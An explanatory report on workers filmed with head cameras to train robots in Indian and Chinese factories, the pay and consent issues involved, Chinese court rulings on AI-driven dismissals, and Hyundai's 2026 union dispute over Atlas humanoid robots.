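At Pearl Global, workers told Scroll that two executives from a firm they did not know handed out the head cameras one by one. The executives said they wanted to find out what people did during their shifts and for how long. "There are cameras in the factory. Why not use those?" one worker asked. A supervisor told Sonu Kumar, a young tailor, that the recordings were for "training", but did not say who or what was being trained. Kumar later said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for a robot.

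Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel did not know what the footage was for, but they said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, and that everyone's pay would rise. Workers asked their supervisors and the camera team several times about the purpose of the footage and got no answer.

Workers at both factories got a carton of Frooti, a mango drink, in return for being filmed. The workers at Pearl Global wondered why they were getting juice.

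The two investigations differ on several basic facts.

| | Scroll | The Wire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories | Pearl Global | Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel |
| Dates | From the first week of April, for a planned week | Two weeks in late March and early April |
| Time wearing the camera | 10 am to 4 pm | The full eight-hour shift |
| Normal working day | 12 hours, six days a week | Eight hours, with an hour or two of overtime a week |
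| Monthly pay | Rs 20,000 to 30,000 | Rs 15,108 (about $160), rising to Rs 18,500 in April |

Overtime could explain most of the difference in pay. A wage of Rs 15,108 for 26 eight-hour days comes to about Rs 73 an hour. Four more hours on each of those days would raise monthly pay to about Rs 22,700 at the ordinary rate, or Rs 30,200 at the double rate that Indian law requires for overtime. These amounts are close to the range Scroll reported, so the two groups may have earned similar hourly wages but worked very different numbers of hours.

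Workers at the different factories may really have worn the camera for different lengths of time, since the tailors who described wearing it all day worked at Pearl Apparel. The dates are harder to reconcile, but the camera team may have reached some of the five floors of Pearl Global's factory later than others.

### Opening the cameras and taking them off

At Pearl Apparel, a young tailor and some friends prised the cameras open, took out the memory cards and put them in their phones. They found three-minute clips of their hands and work, along with everything they had said. Egolab promises in its documents that it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. The cards held the raw recordings, so they do not disprove this, but they show that whoever collected the cameras each evening could listen to the tailors' conversations.

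The team could also tell who was speaking. Scroll reported that the team wrote down each device's serial number next to the wearer's factory ID.

Workers also disliked the cameras for practical reasons. The batteries sat near their temples and heated up, and several people got headaches. One worker complained about having to remove the camera before going to the toilet and being unable to talk to a spouse or chew tobacco unobserved. The worker sometimes switched the camera off.

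Asking to stop wearing the cameras did not work. Veena Devi, who worked at Pearl Apparel, said her supervisor told her to put the camera back on whenever she took it off. So workers took the cameras off repeatedly, or removed them to go to the toilet and did not put them back on. A mid-level manager said that "not even one worker wore it all eight hours." Senior managers telephoned this manager to ask why, because they could not analyse productivity unless workers wore the cameras through the shift.

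No union appears to have organised the resistance. It spread anyway, probably because each act was small and had a good excuse. A worker who openly refused would have stood out, but a supervisor could hardly punish a whole floor for complaining of headaches. At Pearl Global, the camera team also had only six to ten people for the five floors, and the supervisors who were supposed to help could not explain why the cameras mattered.

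The refusal probably hurt the productivity analysis more than the robot training. A report on idle time requires the camera to run all day, but robot developers can discard bad footage. Several workers at Pearl Global grew wary on the third day, when each could already have recorded about twelve hours at six hours a day. By comparison, workers in Build AI's Egocentric-10K dataset contributed less than five hours each on average.

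### What Egolab offered factory owners

Two teenagers from Maharashtra, Raghav Samani and Varun Pareek, founded Egolab in January 2026. Their stated goal was 100 million hours of footage from 100 million factory workers. They offered factory owners a free "labour efficiency report" in exchange for letting them film.

A sample report for a factory owner, which Scroll obtained, ranks a best and a worst worker and compares the factory with others. It puts average idle time at 2.2 hours of an eight-hour day and lost output at about Rs 33,000 a day. At the Rs 73 an hour that Kumar earned before April, 2.2 hours cost about Rs 160 in wages, so Rs 33,000 would cover the idle time of roughly 200 workers. The report attributes 51% of idle time to socialising and says that people from other stations gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2 pm and 3:30 pm.

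An owner could use such a report to raise targets, as the machinists in Roy's shop feared when they hid their spare time. The report may also be inaccurate. Software can detect that two tailors are talking, but it may not reliably distinguish gossip from a question about a difficult seam. The film also will not show whether a worker who has taken off the camera is sewing or resting.

Other factories seem to have received money for taking part, while workers reported no extra pay, according to a Guardian investigation of June 2026 summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*. The companies told the Guardian that they had permission from factory management.

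According to Egolab's documents, the company filmed between 100 and 1,000 volunteers in each factory, and they could withdraw at any time. The workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. When Scroll asked Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, about this, he said the company had obtained consent "in our own way" but did not explain further. Devi's account makes it hard to believe that anyone could withdraw freely, though 20 interviews cannot show how every worker was treated.

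In March 2026, around the time the trials began, the American start-up Build AI bought Egolab for what Samani called "seven figures". Two founders aged 19 and 21 had registered Build AI in Delaware six months earlier. The company says it has raised $22 million from three venture capital firms, one of which has confirmed its investment. Egolab says its data is for companies including Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI, but neither investigation traced footage from the two factories to a particular robot.

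### Wage strikes in the same weeks

While the trials were running, strikes over pay spread through the industrial region around Delhi. Cooking gas had become much more expensive after the war between the United States and Iran, and wages had barely changed for two years. Picketers clashed with police, and the state government raised the minimum wage by 35%.

Workers at Pearl Global stopped work on the shop floor for more than an hour. A day later, over a thousand people stood outside the gate and refused to start the general shift. They returned after the company agreed to raise wages in line with the new minimum. Kumar's pay rose by 22%, less than the minimum did, possibly because he had been earning more than the old minimum.

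These strikes were about wages. Some strikers were also taking off their cameras, but no account lists the cameras among the strikers' demands. Recording resumed after the strike and went on for a day or two, with workers cooperating less and less. After about two weeks, it stopped at both factories without explanation.

The strike may have helped end the trial at Pearl Global by making managers less willing to annoy their workers over a side project. The refusals may have made the footage and the reports too poor to justify continuing. The viral video had also drawn reporters. But Egolab may simply have finished, since Pearl Global executives had told workers to expect a single week. The Wire describes stoppages only at Pearl Global, yet the trial at Pearl Apparel ended too, which is weak evidence that a strike was not necessary to end a trial. Neither manufacturer replied to the reporters,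 and Egolab's only reported answer was Kabra's remark about consent.

The tailors may have got the cameras removed, but nobody outside the companies can say so with confidence. The result of the wage strike is clearer, because the workers went back when the company met their demand.

### People who record for money

Elsewhere in India, people film themselves for pay and know what the video is for. Objectways, a data company in the southern town of Karur, collects and labels such video for robot developers. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife who films herself slicing mangoes with a smartphone strapped to her head, earns just over two dollars per hour of video, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026).

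Objectways also employs people to record tasks on its own premises. One floor is fitted out as a three-bedroom house, where a woman records herself chopping onions. In another room, young men wearing head cameras unscrew bottle caps with handheld robot claws, repeating the task about 100 times.

But Objectways also supplies cameras to people in factories. In *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, carried by Hürriyet Daily News, AFP reported seeing eight people wearing the company's head cameras and smart glasses at a Karur textile factory. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (14 October 2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at Texworth, a factory in Karur. She had worn a camera three times and learned what it was for only when NPR's reporter told her. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

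Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for a six-day week, working from about 9 am to 6 pm. That is about 43 cents an hour, assuming she has an hour's break each day. Home contributors get nearly five times as much, at $2 for an hour of video, although an hour of usable video may take longer than an hour to make. Companies have to offer home contributors something in return because they can refuse to record, whereas in a factory the owner's permission is enough to put cameras on workers' heads.

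Kava reported that Instawork offered market vendors in Bengaluru Rs 300 an hour for five hours a day while they ran their shops as usual. Within days it had cut the rate to Rs 200 for most of them, and some heard it had fallen further. The vendors had no written contract. Instawork said that contributors review the rate before accepting work and can ask it to delete their data, but none of the vendors interviewed knew about the deletion process.

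If Egolab had paid the tailors at Pearl Global even the reduced rate of Rs 200 an hour, each would have received Rs 19,200 for twelve eight-hour days, which is more than Kumar's monthly wage.

The vendors also knew that the robots might one day do their work. Sushmitha, a tailor who owns a cloth shop, said, "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now". Clifton Rosario, a vice president of the All India Central Council of Trade Unions, argued that their consent does not settle whether the arrangement is lawful. He cited a 1982 Supreme Court judgment that treats poverty as a form of compulsion. That case concerned construction workers who were paid less than the minimum wage, so it does not apply well to a shopkeeper earning Rs 200 an hour on top of the day's takings. What happened to the rate supports his other complaint, that a spoken agreement leaves people without proof of the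 terms.

The buyers may be paying much more than the contributors receive. According to one estimate quoted by Scroll, robotics companies will spend between $1.5 billion and $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to a billion hours of video. That is $15 an hour using the two low figures and $50 using the two high ones. Some of the difference between the buyers' price and the contributors' pay covers equipment, checking and labelling. The forecast may also be too high, since Build AI has given away 100,000 hours.

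### The case that robots will take other jobs

Ravi Shankar, head of Objectways, says some jobs ought to go to machines so that people can do better ones. He told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for work that is remote or exhausting, or that they cannot find people to do. His examples were tapping rubber trees, dusting solar panels in the countryside and removing stems from chillies. On this view, robots add to what the existing workforce produces rather than competing with it.

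He also expects robots to cost more than people in India. Astha Kapoor agrees with him, though she is far more critical of the industry. She co-founded the Aapti Institute, a Bengaluru research group that studies technology and society. Robots use a lot of electricity, which is expensive and unreliable in much of the country. Objectways runs large generators to keep its buildings powered.

Collecting the data also creates work. Many staff at the Karur site spend their days labelling video for a household robot, according to The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026). Instawork advertised jobs recording kitchen tasks at Rs 25,000 a month, more than Kumar earned after the strike. These jobs could disappear once robots need less human video, and The Star's headline includes the words "for a while".

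Cost is a fairly strong reason for a factory in Karur not to replace its workers with robots. A household robot on sale for $20,000 costs as much as Kirubakaran would earn in more than 18 years, not counting power or repairs. But Objectways also trains robots to do repetitive industrial jobs for foreign clients. An American worker on the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns $20,000 in about 16 months of full-time work. If a robot at that price could pack aprons or sew shirts, a company might put it in a factory near its American customers. Kirubakaran could then lose her job because the orders had moved there, even if no robot ever came to India.

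That kind of robot may be a long way off. One of the Pearl Global tailors thought a machine might be able to stitch a shirt but doubted it could ever stitch a coat. Amit Basole, an economist at Azim Premji University, doubts that Indian policy is agile enough to retrain displaced workers and move them into other occupations if such robots do arrive.

### Consent rules that begin in 2027

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, dates from 2023, but most of it was not yet in force when the tailors put on the cameras. The government began bringing it into effect in stages on 14 November 2025. The substantive provisions start on 14 May 2027, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*. They include the rules on notice, consent and individuals' rights, according to Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025*.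 IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that the minister responsible had talked of shortening the wait to a year, but in September 2026 lawyers were still planning for a start in May 2027.

Egolab told factory owners that its recording complied with the Act, although the Act's main duties would not apply for more than a year.

Since 14 November 2026, companies have been able to apply to register as consent managers, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). Consent managers let people give, check and withdraw permission to use their data through a single service. This could help a vendor in Bengaluru who wants Instawork to delete a recording, but it would be much less help to a tailor whose supervisor is standing by the machine with a camera headband.

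Even after May 2027, an employer may not always need consent. *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* (Pasi, 2026) cites section 7(i) of the Act, which lets employers process personal data without consent for purposes of employment or to protect themselves from loss. Pasi thinks a report on idle time would plausibly qualify, but selling the footage to a robotics company would not. If courts agree, an owner could still order tailors to wear the cameras for the report, but Egolab would need the tailors' consent to use the same footage for robots.

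The Act also covers only personal data. Footage filed under a tailor's factory ID is clearly about an identifiable person. But Egolab could remove the ID, blur the faces and cut the sound, and argue that what remains is no longer personal. Pasi notes that the Act gives no explicit test for when data stops being personal. A buyer in California who receives only footage of anonymous hands may therefore have no obligations to the tailor under Indian law.

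### A harm to people who were never filmed

Kapoor has a broader objection that a stricter consent rule would not resolve. She told Scroll that it doesn't matter whose hand is making the cloth, because nobody can match the person whose data trains a model to the person the model harms. A sewing robot may take the job of a tailor in another state who never wore a camera, after the tailor who was filmed has retired. She argues that workers need "collective data rights" because the recording affects them as a group.

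Privacy law is badly suited to protecting workers from competition with the robots they train. It limits what others can learn about a person, but a robot company does not want to learn anything about a particular tailor. Even if every face were blurred and every consent form signed, tailors would face the same competition from robots. Individual consent is also weak protection, because one person's refusal changes almost nothing when others agree.

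Kapoor does not specify who would hold a collective right or what it would allow them to do. It might let an elected committee veto recording, negotiate a fee, or limit who can buy the film. A right covering only one factory would probably achieve little, because Egolab could go to another. One covering a whole industry would need an organisation able to bargain for it. Fewer than a fifth of Indian factory employees have even a written contract, according to The Wire. The migrant workers at Pearl Global would need some protection from dismissal before they could safely use such a right.

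India's unions have so far responded to head cameras mostly with public comments. Amarjeet Kaur, general secretary of the All India Trade Union Congress, told Arab News in April that the union did not oppose new technology but that "you have to protect the livelihood of everybody". By late 2026, no union appeared to have signed an agreement on head cameras with an Indian garment maker.

The government has looked mainly at filming outside factories. In May 2026, after customers complained about their privacy, the IT ministry began looking into Pronto, a home-cleaning app whose workers had filmed inside customers' houses. Business Standard (2026) reported that Pronto said filming required customers' consent. Pasi points out that the cleaners wearing the cameras hardly feature in those consent arrangements. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports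 that the ministry also opened an inquiry into Human Archive, a start-up that puts camera headsets on gig workers. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a public finding.

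## Robot training in Chinese factories and data centres

Videos of garment workers wearing head cameras have also added to fears about factories in China. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, described Chinese factories using cameras and sensors to teach robots their workers' jobs, but acknowledged that some of the viral footage came from elsewhere. It named one Chinese company, the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, but did not name any factory where workers wore head cameras. The clip that spread in April 2026 came from the Indian factory in Gurugram. Such videos are poor evidence about China unless someone has identified the factory.

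Chinese companies hire people specially to demonstrate tasks to robots, and some factories also record their own production workers. The first practice is better documented, because reporters have visited the training centres and interviewed named staff. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026) put the number of state-funded centres at more than 40, about two dozen of them fully operational. The evidence that factories record their production workers comes mostly from companies that sell the data and from one garment worker whose real name is not public.

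### A day at the Wuhan centre

Chen Wenhai, 23, trains robots at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan. He wears a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit, and a humanoid robot about his height copies his movements in real time, a form of teleoperation. When he closes his hand, the robot's five fingers curl. He guides the robot to grind coffee beans, lift a cup and pour hot water. The centre has more than 20 mock settings, including kitchens, hospitals and supermarkets.

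Even a simple movement often takes hundreds or thousands of repetitions, according to Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* (2026). Only about three and a half hours of Chen's eight-hour day produce usable data. He spends the rest correcting movements and trying again.

In November, Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) described what appears to be the same centre. It had 40 trainers, averaging just over 20 years old, who produced more than 20,000 usable records a day, or about 500 each. If the others also get three and a half usable hours from a shift, each record lasts about 25 seconds.

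Xinhua did not report what Chen earns, but pay for this work varies widely. The demonstrators in 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* earned 120 yuan (about $18) a day, and some left within a month. Labour agencies that hire directly offer 200 to 300 yuan for five to eight hours, according to 北京日报's *具身智能产业发展打开灵活就业新通道 数据采集员上岗给机器人当“老师”* (2026). The same newspaper interviewed a woman who was hired through a middleman at 15 yuan an hour and took home 147 yuan for a long day after an insurance deduction. One data company told the newspaper that it paid 70 yuan for each usable hour. Hu's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (2026) reported that Wang Yanan, a former food-delivery rider in a small city, usually makes 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month by recording household and other tasks. He considers it a good job for a city of that size.

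The work can be hard on the body. A young man who gave his name as Xiaoyuan told 北京日报 that he wore a heavy head camera and held a mechanical gripper. He could not move his head much without spoiling the recording, and his arms went numb from holding the same position through dozens of repetitions.

Companies generally pay the demonstrators for their time and keep the recordings. AgiBot owns a site in a Shanghai suburb that runs 17 hours a day, and the company trains its own robots on the data, according to Gulf Today (2025). Other centres depend partly on public money. When Beijing's first humanoid robot data training centre opened in Shijingshan district in 2025, the district provided the premises and funding, and a robotics company supplied the equipment and staff, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in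 Shijingshan* (2025).

### Demonstrators who do not hold the job

A tailor who wears a head camera may be training a robot that could compete for the same work, which is a reason to slow down or hide a shortcut. Chen has no such reason, because he does not make coffee for a living. Workers who do have not been asked to take part, so they cannot stop the recording by refusing.

The robot maker Leju built a larger centre in Shijingshan with the district government. It had nearly 200 trainers and 100 robots in April 2026, according to *Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026). The trainers practise with the robots in full-scale copies of workplaces, including a car workshop. Leju then won a contract with the carmaker FAW Hongqi, and the first robots trained at the centre began factory work, moving boxes and sorting parts. The carmaker probably did not need its own workers to demonstrate these tasks, because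 hired trainers could do so in a mock workshop.

The trainers have little bargaining power either. A new trainer can work alone after a day or two of instruction and becomes fully proficient in about a month, so the centre can fairly easily replace anyone who leaves. Trainers mostly complain about pay, strain and boredom, which a company could address without promising anything to the factory workers whose jobs the robots might take.

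This arrangement works best for tasks that almost anyone can learn quickly. Hou reported that the robots could not yet tighten precision screws, a job senior technicians still do. A company that wanted to automate it would probably have to bargain with a technician for a demonstration.

Robots can threaten jobs even while they are slower than people. The Leju centre's director, Wang Qiang, said its robots worked at about 70% of a skilled worker's efficiency. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites a lower estimate for humanoids in Chinese factories, about half the efficiency of humans. But a robot can work more than one shift. One running 20 hours a day would do as much as a skilled worker does in 14 hours by Wang's figure, or 10 hours by the lower one. Both are longer than an ordinary eight-hour shift, although the robot might still cost too much or need supervision.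 Wang also said that assembly-line jobs were hard to fill. If so, some of the robots may be filling vacancies rather than replacing workers.

The demonstrators' own jobs may not last. News broke on 28 August 2026 that Beijing's first training centre had suspended operations (喻, 2026, *具身智能迈向2.0*). RealMan, which ran the centre in its early days, called this an upgrade. The centre had collected roughly ten million recordings, but a company representative said they came from what was essentially a laboratory and that robots needed data from real workplaces and homes. In a factory, parts arrive crooked and people get in the way, while the light and objects in a training centre stay the same.

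Cost is another reason to record in factories. A demonstrator who earns 120 yuan a day and produces three and a half hours of usable recordings costs about 34 yuan in wages per usable hour. A production worker is already earning a wage, so the data company pays only the extra for wearing a camera. The footage is less useful than a teleoperated recording, but making it doesn't require a robot. As companies move out of the training centres, they are again recording people whose jobs may be at risk.

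### Ten yuan an hour at the sewing machine

*一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a sewing worker it calls Zhang Li. Her garment factory gave its workers a headlamp-like device with a small camera at the front and offered them an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour to wear it while working as usual. Soon nearly everyone in the factory was wearing one. The cameras film them spreading, folding and stitching cloth.

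Zhang did not think much about it. The device was tiring to wear for long periods, but the work was the same and she earned more. Many of her colleagues did not know or much care where the video went. 易 does not name the factory or its location, so other reporters cannot easily check the account. 易 also does not say whether workers could refuse to wear the camera and keep the same job on the same terms.

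The payment may explain why these workers kept their cameras on while the tailors near Delhi, who got a mango drink, kept taking theirs off. Zhang would earn an extra 80 yuan for an eight-hour day, or 2,080 yuan over 26 days. With nearly everyone else recording, she had little to gain by refusing, so her acceptance does not show that 10 yuan an hour is fair pay.

Buyers pay far more than that. 易 found that video and other data recorded without a robot sold for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour, and teleoperated data for 500 to 1,000. The difference is not all profit, partly because buyers reject some of the footage. If Zhang records 100 hours and the buyer accepts 40, she receives 1,000 yuan and the footage sells for 4,000 to 12,000, so her share is 8% to 25%.

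Even people who sign up to record may earn less than they expect. In October, 易 tried a platform run by Mifeng, a data company that grew out of AgiBot. Staff had advertised 45 yuan an hour, but the basic rate was 20, and the rest was a bonus for people who recorded enough in a day. 易 spent half an hour on chores such as wiping tables. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. Contributors also rent the camera, normally for about 39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate they need about two accepted hours to cover the rent. Zhang has no such expense, as far as 易 reports, and earns her 10 yuan for the time she wears the device.

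Zhang's factory is probably not unusual. Two data suppliers in the southern province of Guangdong told Rest of World, a technology news site, that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories whose workers wore head cameras and wrist sensors. Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate their reach, but these two also said some factory owners were reluctant because they feared the equipment would slow their workers down.

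One of the suppliers, Carson Lin, pays factories for the data and tells their owners that trained robots will one day work there. Workers who heard this might ask for more than 10 yuan an hour, or for a job guarantee. The owners can sell the footage now and perhaps replace some of the staff later, so they have little reason to tell the workers.

JD.com, a large online retailer, plans to do this on a much larger scale. It wants to collect 10 million hours of video in two years and eventually to involve 100,000 of its own employees and 500,000 other people. In Suqian, its founder's home city, it has recruited care-home staff, kiwifruit farm workers and residents who film their housework. Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in Shandong province, earns 20 yuan an hour for filming her chores for six hours a day. "No one had paid me to cook and do laundry before," she told Rest of World. Her hourly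 rate is twice Zhang's supplement, but she doesn't also earn a factory wage. She is also unlikely to lose a job because of the recordings, since no one employed her to do the housework.

There is some evidence that footage like Zhang's is useful to robot makers. In November 2026 the chip company Nvidia released GR00T 2, a general control model for robots trained partly on more than 400,000 hours of first-person video. 易 reported that average progress towards completion across 72 test tasks rose from 50% without the video to 70% with all of it. But Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating one clip 100,000 times would add little useful information. A factory where hundreds of people sew the same few seams may soon have little new footage to sell. The 10-yuan supplement could then end well before any robot arrives, leaving the workers with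 their old wage and no say over the recordings.

### Whether replacement by AI justifies dismissal

Zhang may have some protection if a machine eventually takes over her work. In April 2026, news emerged that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court had ruled for a man whose employer dismissed him after AI took over his job. The court identified him only by his surname, Zhou. He was a quality-assurance supervisor at a technology company, where he checked the accuracy of answers from AI language models. He earned 300,000 yuan (about $43,900) a year, and the company offered him a lower position at 180,000 yuan, a 40% pay cut. When he refused, it ended his contract.

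Zhou sought more compensation through arbitration and won. The company sued in 2025 and lost, first in a district court and then on appeal, according to Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*. The appeal court found that the company was not downsizing or in operating difficulties, and that AI had not made it impossible to continue the contract. It also found the alternative job unreasonable because of the pay cut. Under Chinese labour law, a "major change in objective circumstances" can help an employer justify a dismissal, but the court held that replacement by AI does not qualify on its own, as reported in Mediaweek's *Chinese court rules companies can't fire people if AI takes their job* (2026).

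A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar conclusion the year before. A technology company had dismissed an employee who handled map data after switching his work to AI. The panel decided that the switch was a business choice, not an uncontrollable event. It ruled the dismissal illegal because the company was making the employee bear the consequences of its new technology.

Neither man worked in a factory, and software replaced both. Pak mentions several such disputes in Chinese cities but describes only these two. The Beijing panel's reasoning seems to apply to factories too, since buying a sewing robot is also a business choice. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) called the Hangzhou ruling a significant precedent for labour rights. Officials may welcome that protection for now, because the economy is slowing and many young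 people are out of work. Fortune (2026) reports that Communist Party planners have signalled that they want a stable labour market, even as the leadership urges industry to adopt AI.

The rulings would still leave a garment factory several ways to cut jobs. If it lost orders, it could cite business difficulties as the reason for dismissals, which the Hangzhou court treated separately from replacement by AI. It could also pay compensation and count it as part of the cost of the robot. If it stopped hiring as tailors retired or left, the recordings could help reduce the number of sewing jobs without any dismissal for Zhang or anyone else in the factory to challenge.

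## The Hyundai union and the Atlas humanoid robot, 2026

The union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, objected to a humanoid robot two years before it was due to start work, whereas the two Chinese employees who won their cases challenged their replacement by AI after losing their jobs. The first factory to get the robot was in the US state of Georgia. Union members went on strike in the summer of 2026 over pay and, to a disputed extent, over the robot.

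### A warning in January

Hyundai Motor Group owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes Atlas, a humanoid robot about 1.9 metres tall. In January 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, the group presented a version of Atlas meant for mass production. It plans to use the robot from 2028 at Metaplant, its new car factory in Georgia, starting with parts sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order in which cars on the assembly line will need them. The order matters because consecutive cars can have different seats and trim. The group wants Atlas to start assembling parts in 2030.

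*'로봇 3만대 시대 준비'⋯현대차그룹, 로봇 사업 체계 구체화* (최, 2026) reported that Kia, the group's other main carmaker, will follow at its own Georgia factory in the second half of 2029. The group plans to use at least 25,000 of the robots worldwide, but has set no date for its Korean factories.

The union responded on 22 January. In an internal letter described in Reuters' *Hyundai Labor Union Sounds Alarm on Plan to Deploy Humanoid Robots* (2026), it warned of "employment shocks" and said that no robot using new technology could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management.

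*현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”* (김, 2026) reported the union's comparison of labor and robot costs. By the union's account, staffing one position around the clock takes three workers, who cost 300 million won (about $217,000) a year at an average salary of 100 million won, while a robot, once bought, costs only its maintenance. The union also complained that two of Hyundai's Korean plants were short of work because the company had moved production to Georgia.

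Like the garment workers in Karur, Hyundai's Korean workers could lose work to robots abroad, even if the Korean plants had none. This may be why the union opposed Hyundai's plans for assembly lines abroad as well as at home (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment*, 2026).

### Sixty hours on strike

Wage talks began on 6 May and broke down in June. On 24 June, 34,371 of the union's 39,668 members, or 86.65%, voted to strike (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reported that 92% of all members had backed the strike, but 92% was the share of the 37,348 who voted. On 25 June a state labour committee suspended its mediation, which gave the union the legal right to strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

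From 13 to 15 July, workers on each shift went home two hours early. Later stoppages lasted four hours, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike since 2016. Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in total. Because Hyundai runs two shifts, its production lines stopped for 120 hours.

Reports of the lost sales range from "more than 1 trillion won" to the 2.35 trillion won given in *현대차 임단협 최종 타결···성과급 400%+1270만원* (황, 2026). The higher estimates are based on lost production. Hyundai's Korean plants make about 460 cars an hour, so they made about 55,200 fewer cars over 120 hours without production. At roughly 42 million won each, those cars would have sold for 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion). A loss of 1 trillion won would correspond to only about 24,000 cars, so that figure may date from earlier in the strikes. All these estimates measure sales, not profit, and Hyundai could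 build some of those cars later.

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. Hyundai agreed to raise base pay by 100,000 won (about $72) a month and to give each worker a bonus of 400% of monthly base pay, a lump sum of 12.7 million won, and 15 company shares. Yonhap's *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put the lump sum at 12.5 million won, but Korean reports published after the members' vote give 12.7 million. Yonhap also put the union's membership at 400,000, about ten times the actual number.

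Members accepted the deal on 31 August. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reported that 19,183 of the 31,166 voters (61.55%) were in favour. The union estimated the deal was worth about 40 million won ($29,000) to each member. Even so, 11,914 members voted against it and 8,472 did not vote.

### What the union got on robots

Lee reported in June that the union's formal demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". *今天，现代汽车罢工了，怕机器人抢饭碗* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, lists more specific demands, including transfers instead of layoffs for workers whose jobs Hyundai automates.

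| The union's demand | Result by 31 August |
| --- | --- |
| No new-technology robots without the union's agreement | Hyundai will share information on new projects, and both sides will respond jointly to new technology |
| Guaranteed jobs and working conditions as AI arrives | 500 new production workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Transfers instead of layoffs for workers whose jobs Hyundai automates | No reported commitment |
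| Fixed monthly pay | A joint task force to study it |

Under the reported terms, Hyundai has to inform the union and work with it on a response, but the company can go ahead even if they disagree. The union therefore lacks the kind of veto that German works councils have over some technology. Hyundai also said that both sides regard robotics and AI as essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. The union could now find it harder to argue that a Korean factory should have no humanoids.

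The union can still make installing a robot expensive for Hyundai by stopping the Korean lines. Hyundai's collective agreement has long required the company to notify the union of plans for new machinery and discuss them in a joint committee. That clause may give the union more influence than the August deal. The 2026 talks were mainly about wages. The broader collective agreement is due for renegotiation in 2027, so the union will have another chance to ask for a written guarantee before Atlas starts work in Georgia.

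*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the 500 hires as part of a compromise between the pace of automation and job security. But the union lost about 2,500 members between its strike vote in August 2025, when it had 42,180, and June 2026, probably mostly to retirement. The 500 hires, spread over two years, would replace only a fifth of those members. They also don't protect current workers, and Hyundai could still reduce its workforce by not replacing people who retire.

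### The 2026 change to strike law

In August 2025, South Korea's parliament changed the country's strike law by amending the trade union act, with effect from 10 March 2026. Koreans call the amendment the Yellow Envelope Law, after the envelopes in which supporters sent money to strikers whom a court had ordered to pay damages.

Before the amendment, workers could lawfully strike over matters such as pay, hours and dismissal. The courts treated restructuring as a decision for management, so a union that struck to stop it usually risked being sued. The amendment widened the definition of a labour dispute to include management decisions that affect working conditions. Decisions that substantially change working conditions can now be a subject of collective bargaining, according to Darth Sahara's article on a Russian technology site, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано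 с бастующими рабочими* (2026).

How much this helps Hyundai's workers depends on what the company decides. If it announced that Atlas would take over parts sequencing in Ulsan, the south-eastern city where it has its largest plant, and that the current staff would have to move, the decision would clearly affect working conditions. A plan for robots in Georgia would be a harder case, because the union would have to show that it would affect jobs in Korea, for instance because production was moving. Labour ministry guidance suggests that unions cannot demand talks over a business decision alone, but can demand talks on job security once the decision can be expected to lead to layoffs or transfers.

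Even when the law applies, it requires the employer to negotiate, but not to agree. In practice, it makes a strike over robots less risky for the union. The amendment also limits the damages that companies can claim from strikers. Hyundai had ten damages claims and asset seizures pending over union activities and agreed in August to drop them all, according to *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026).

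The summer's strikes did not test the new rule, because the union was also demanding higher pay and could have struck lawfully under the old rule. A strike over Atlas alone, after Hyundai had met the union's pay demands, would be a clearer test.

### Why a robot can cut pay before it cuts jobs

Hyundai moved its production workers from hourly wages to monthly salaries in 2012, but it still pays for overtime and night work by the hour. The union wants what it calls a complete monthly wage, which would fold those payments into the fixed salary. *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026) explains that this would keep workers' incomes stable after humanoids arrive.

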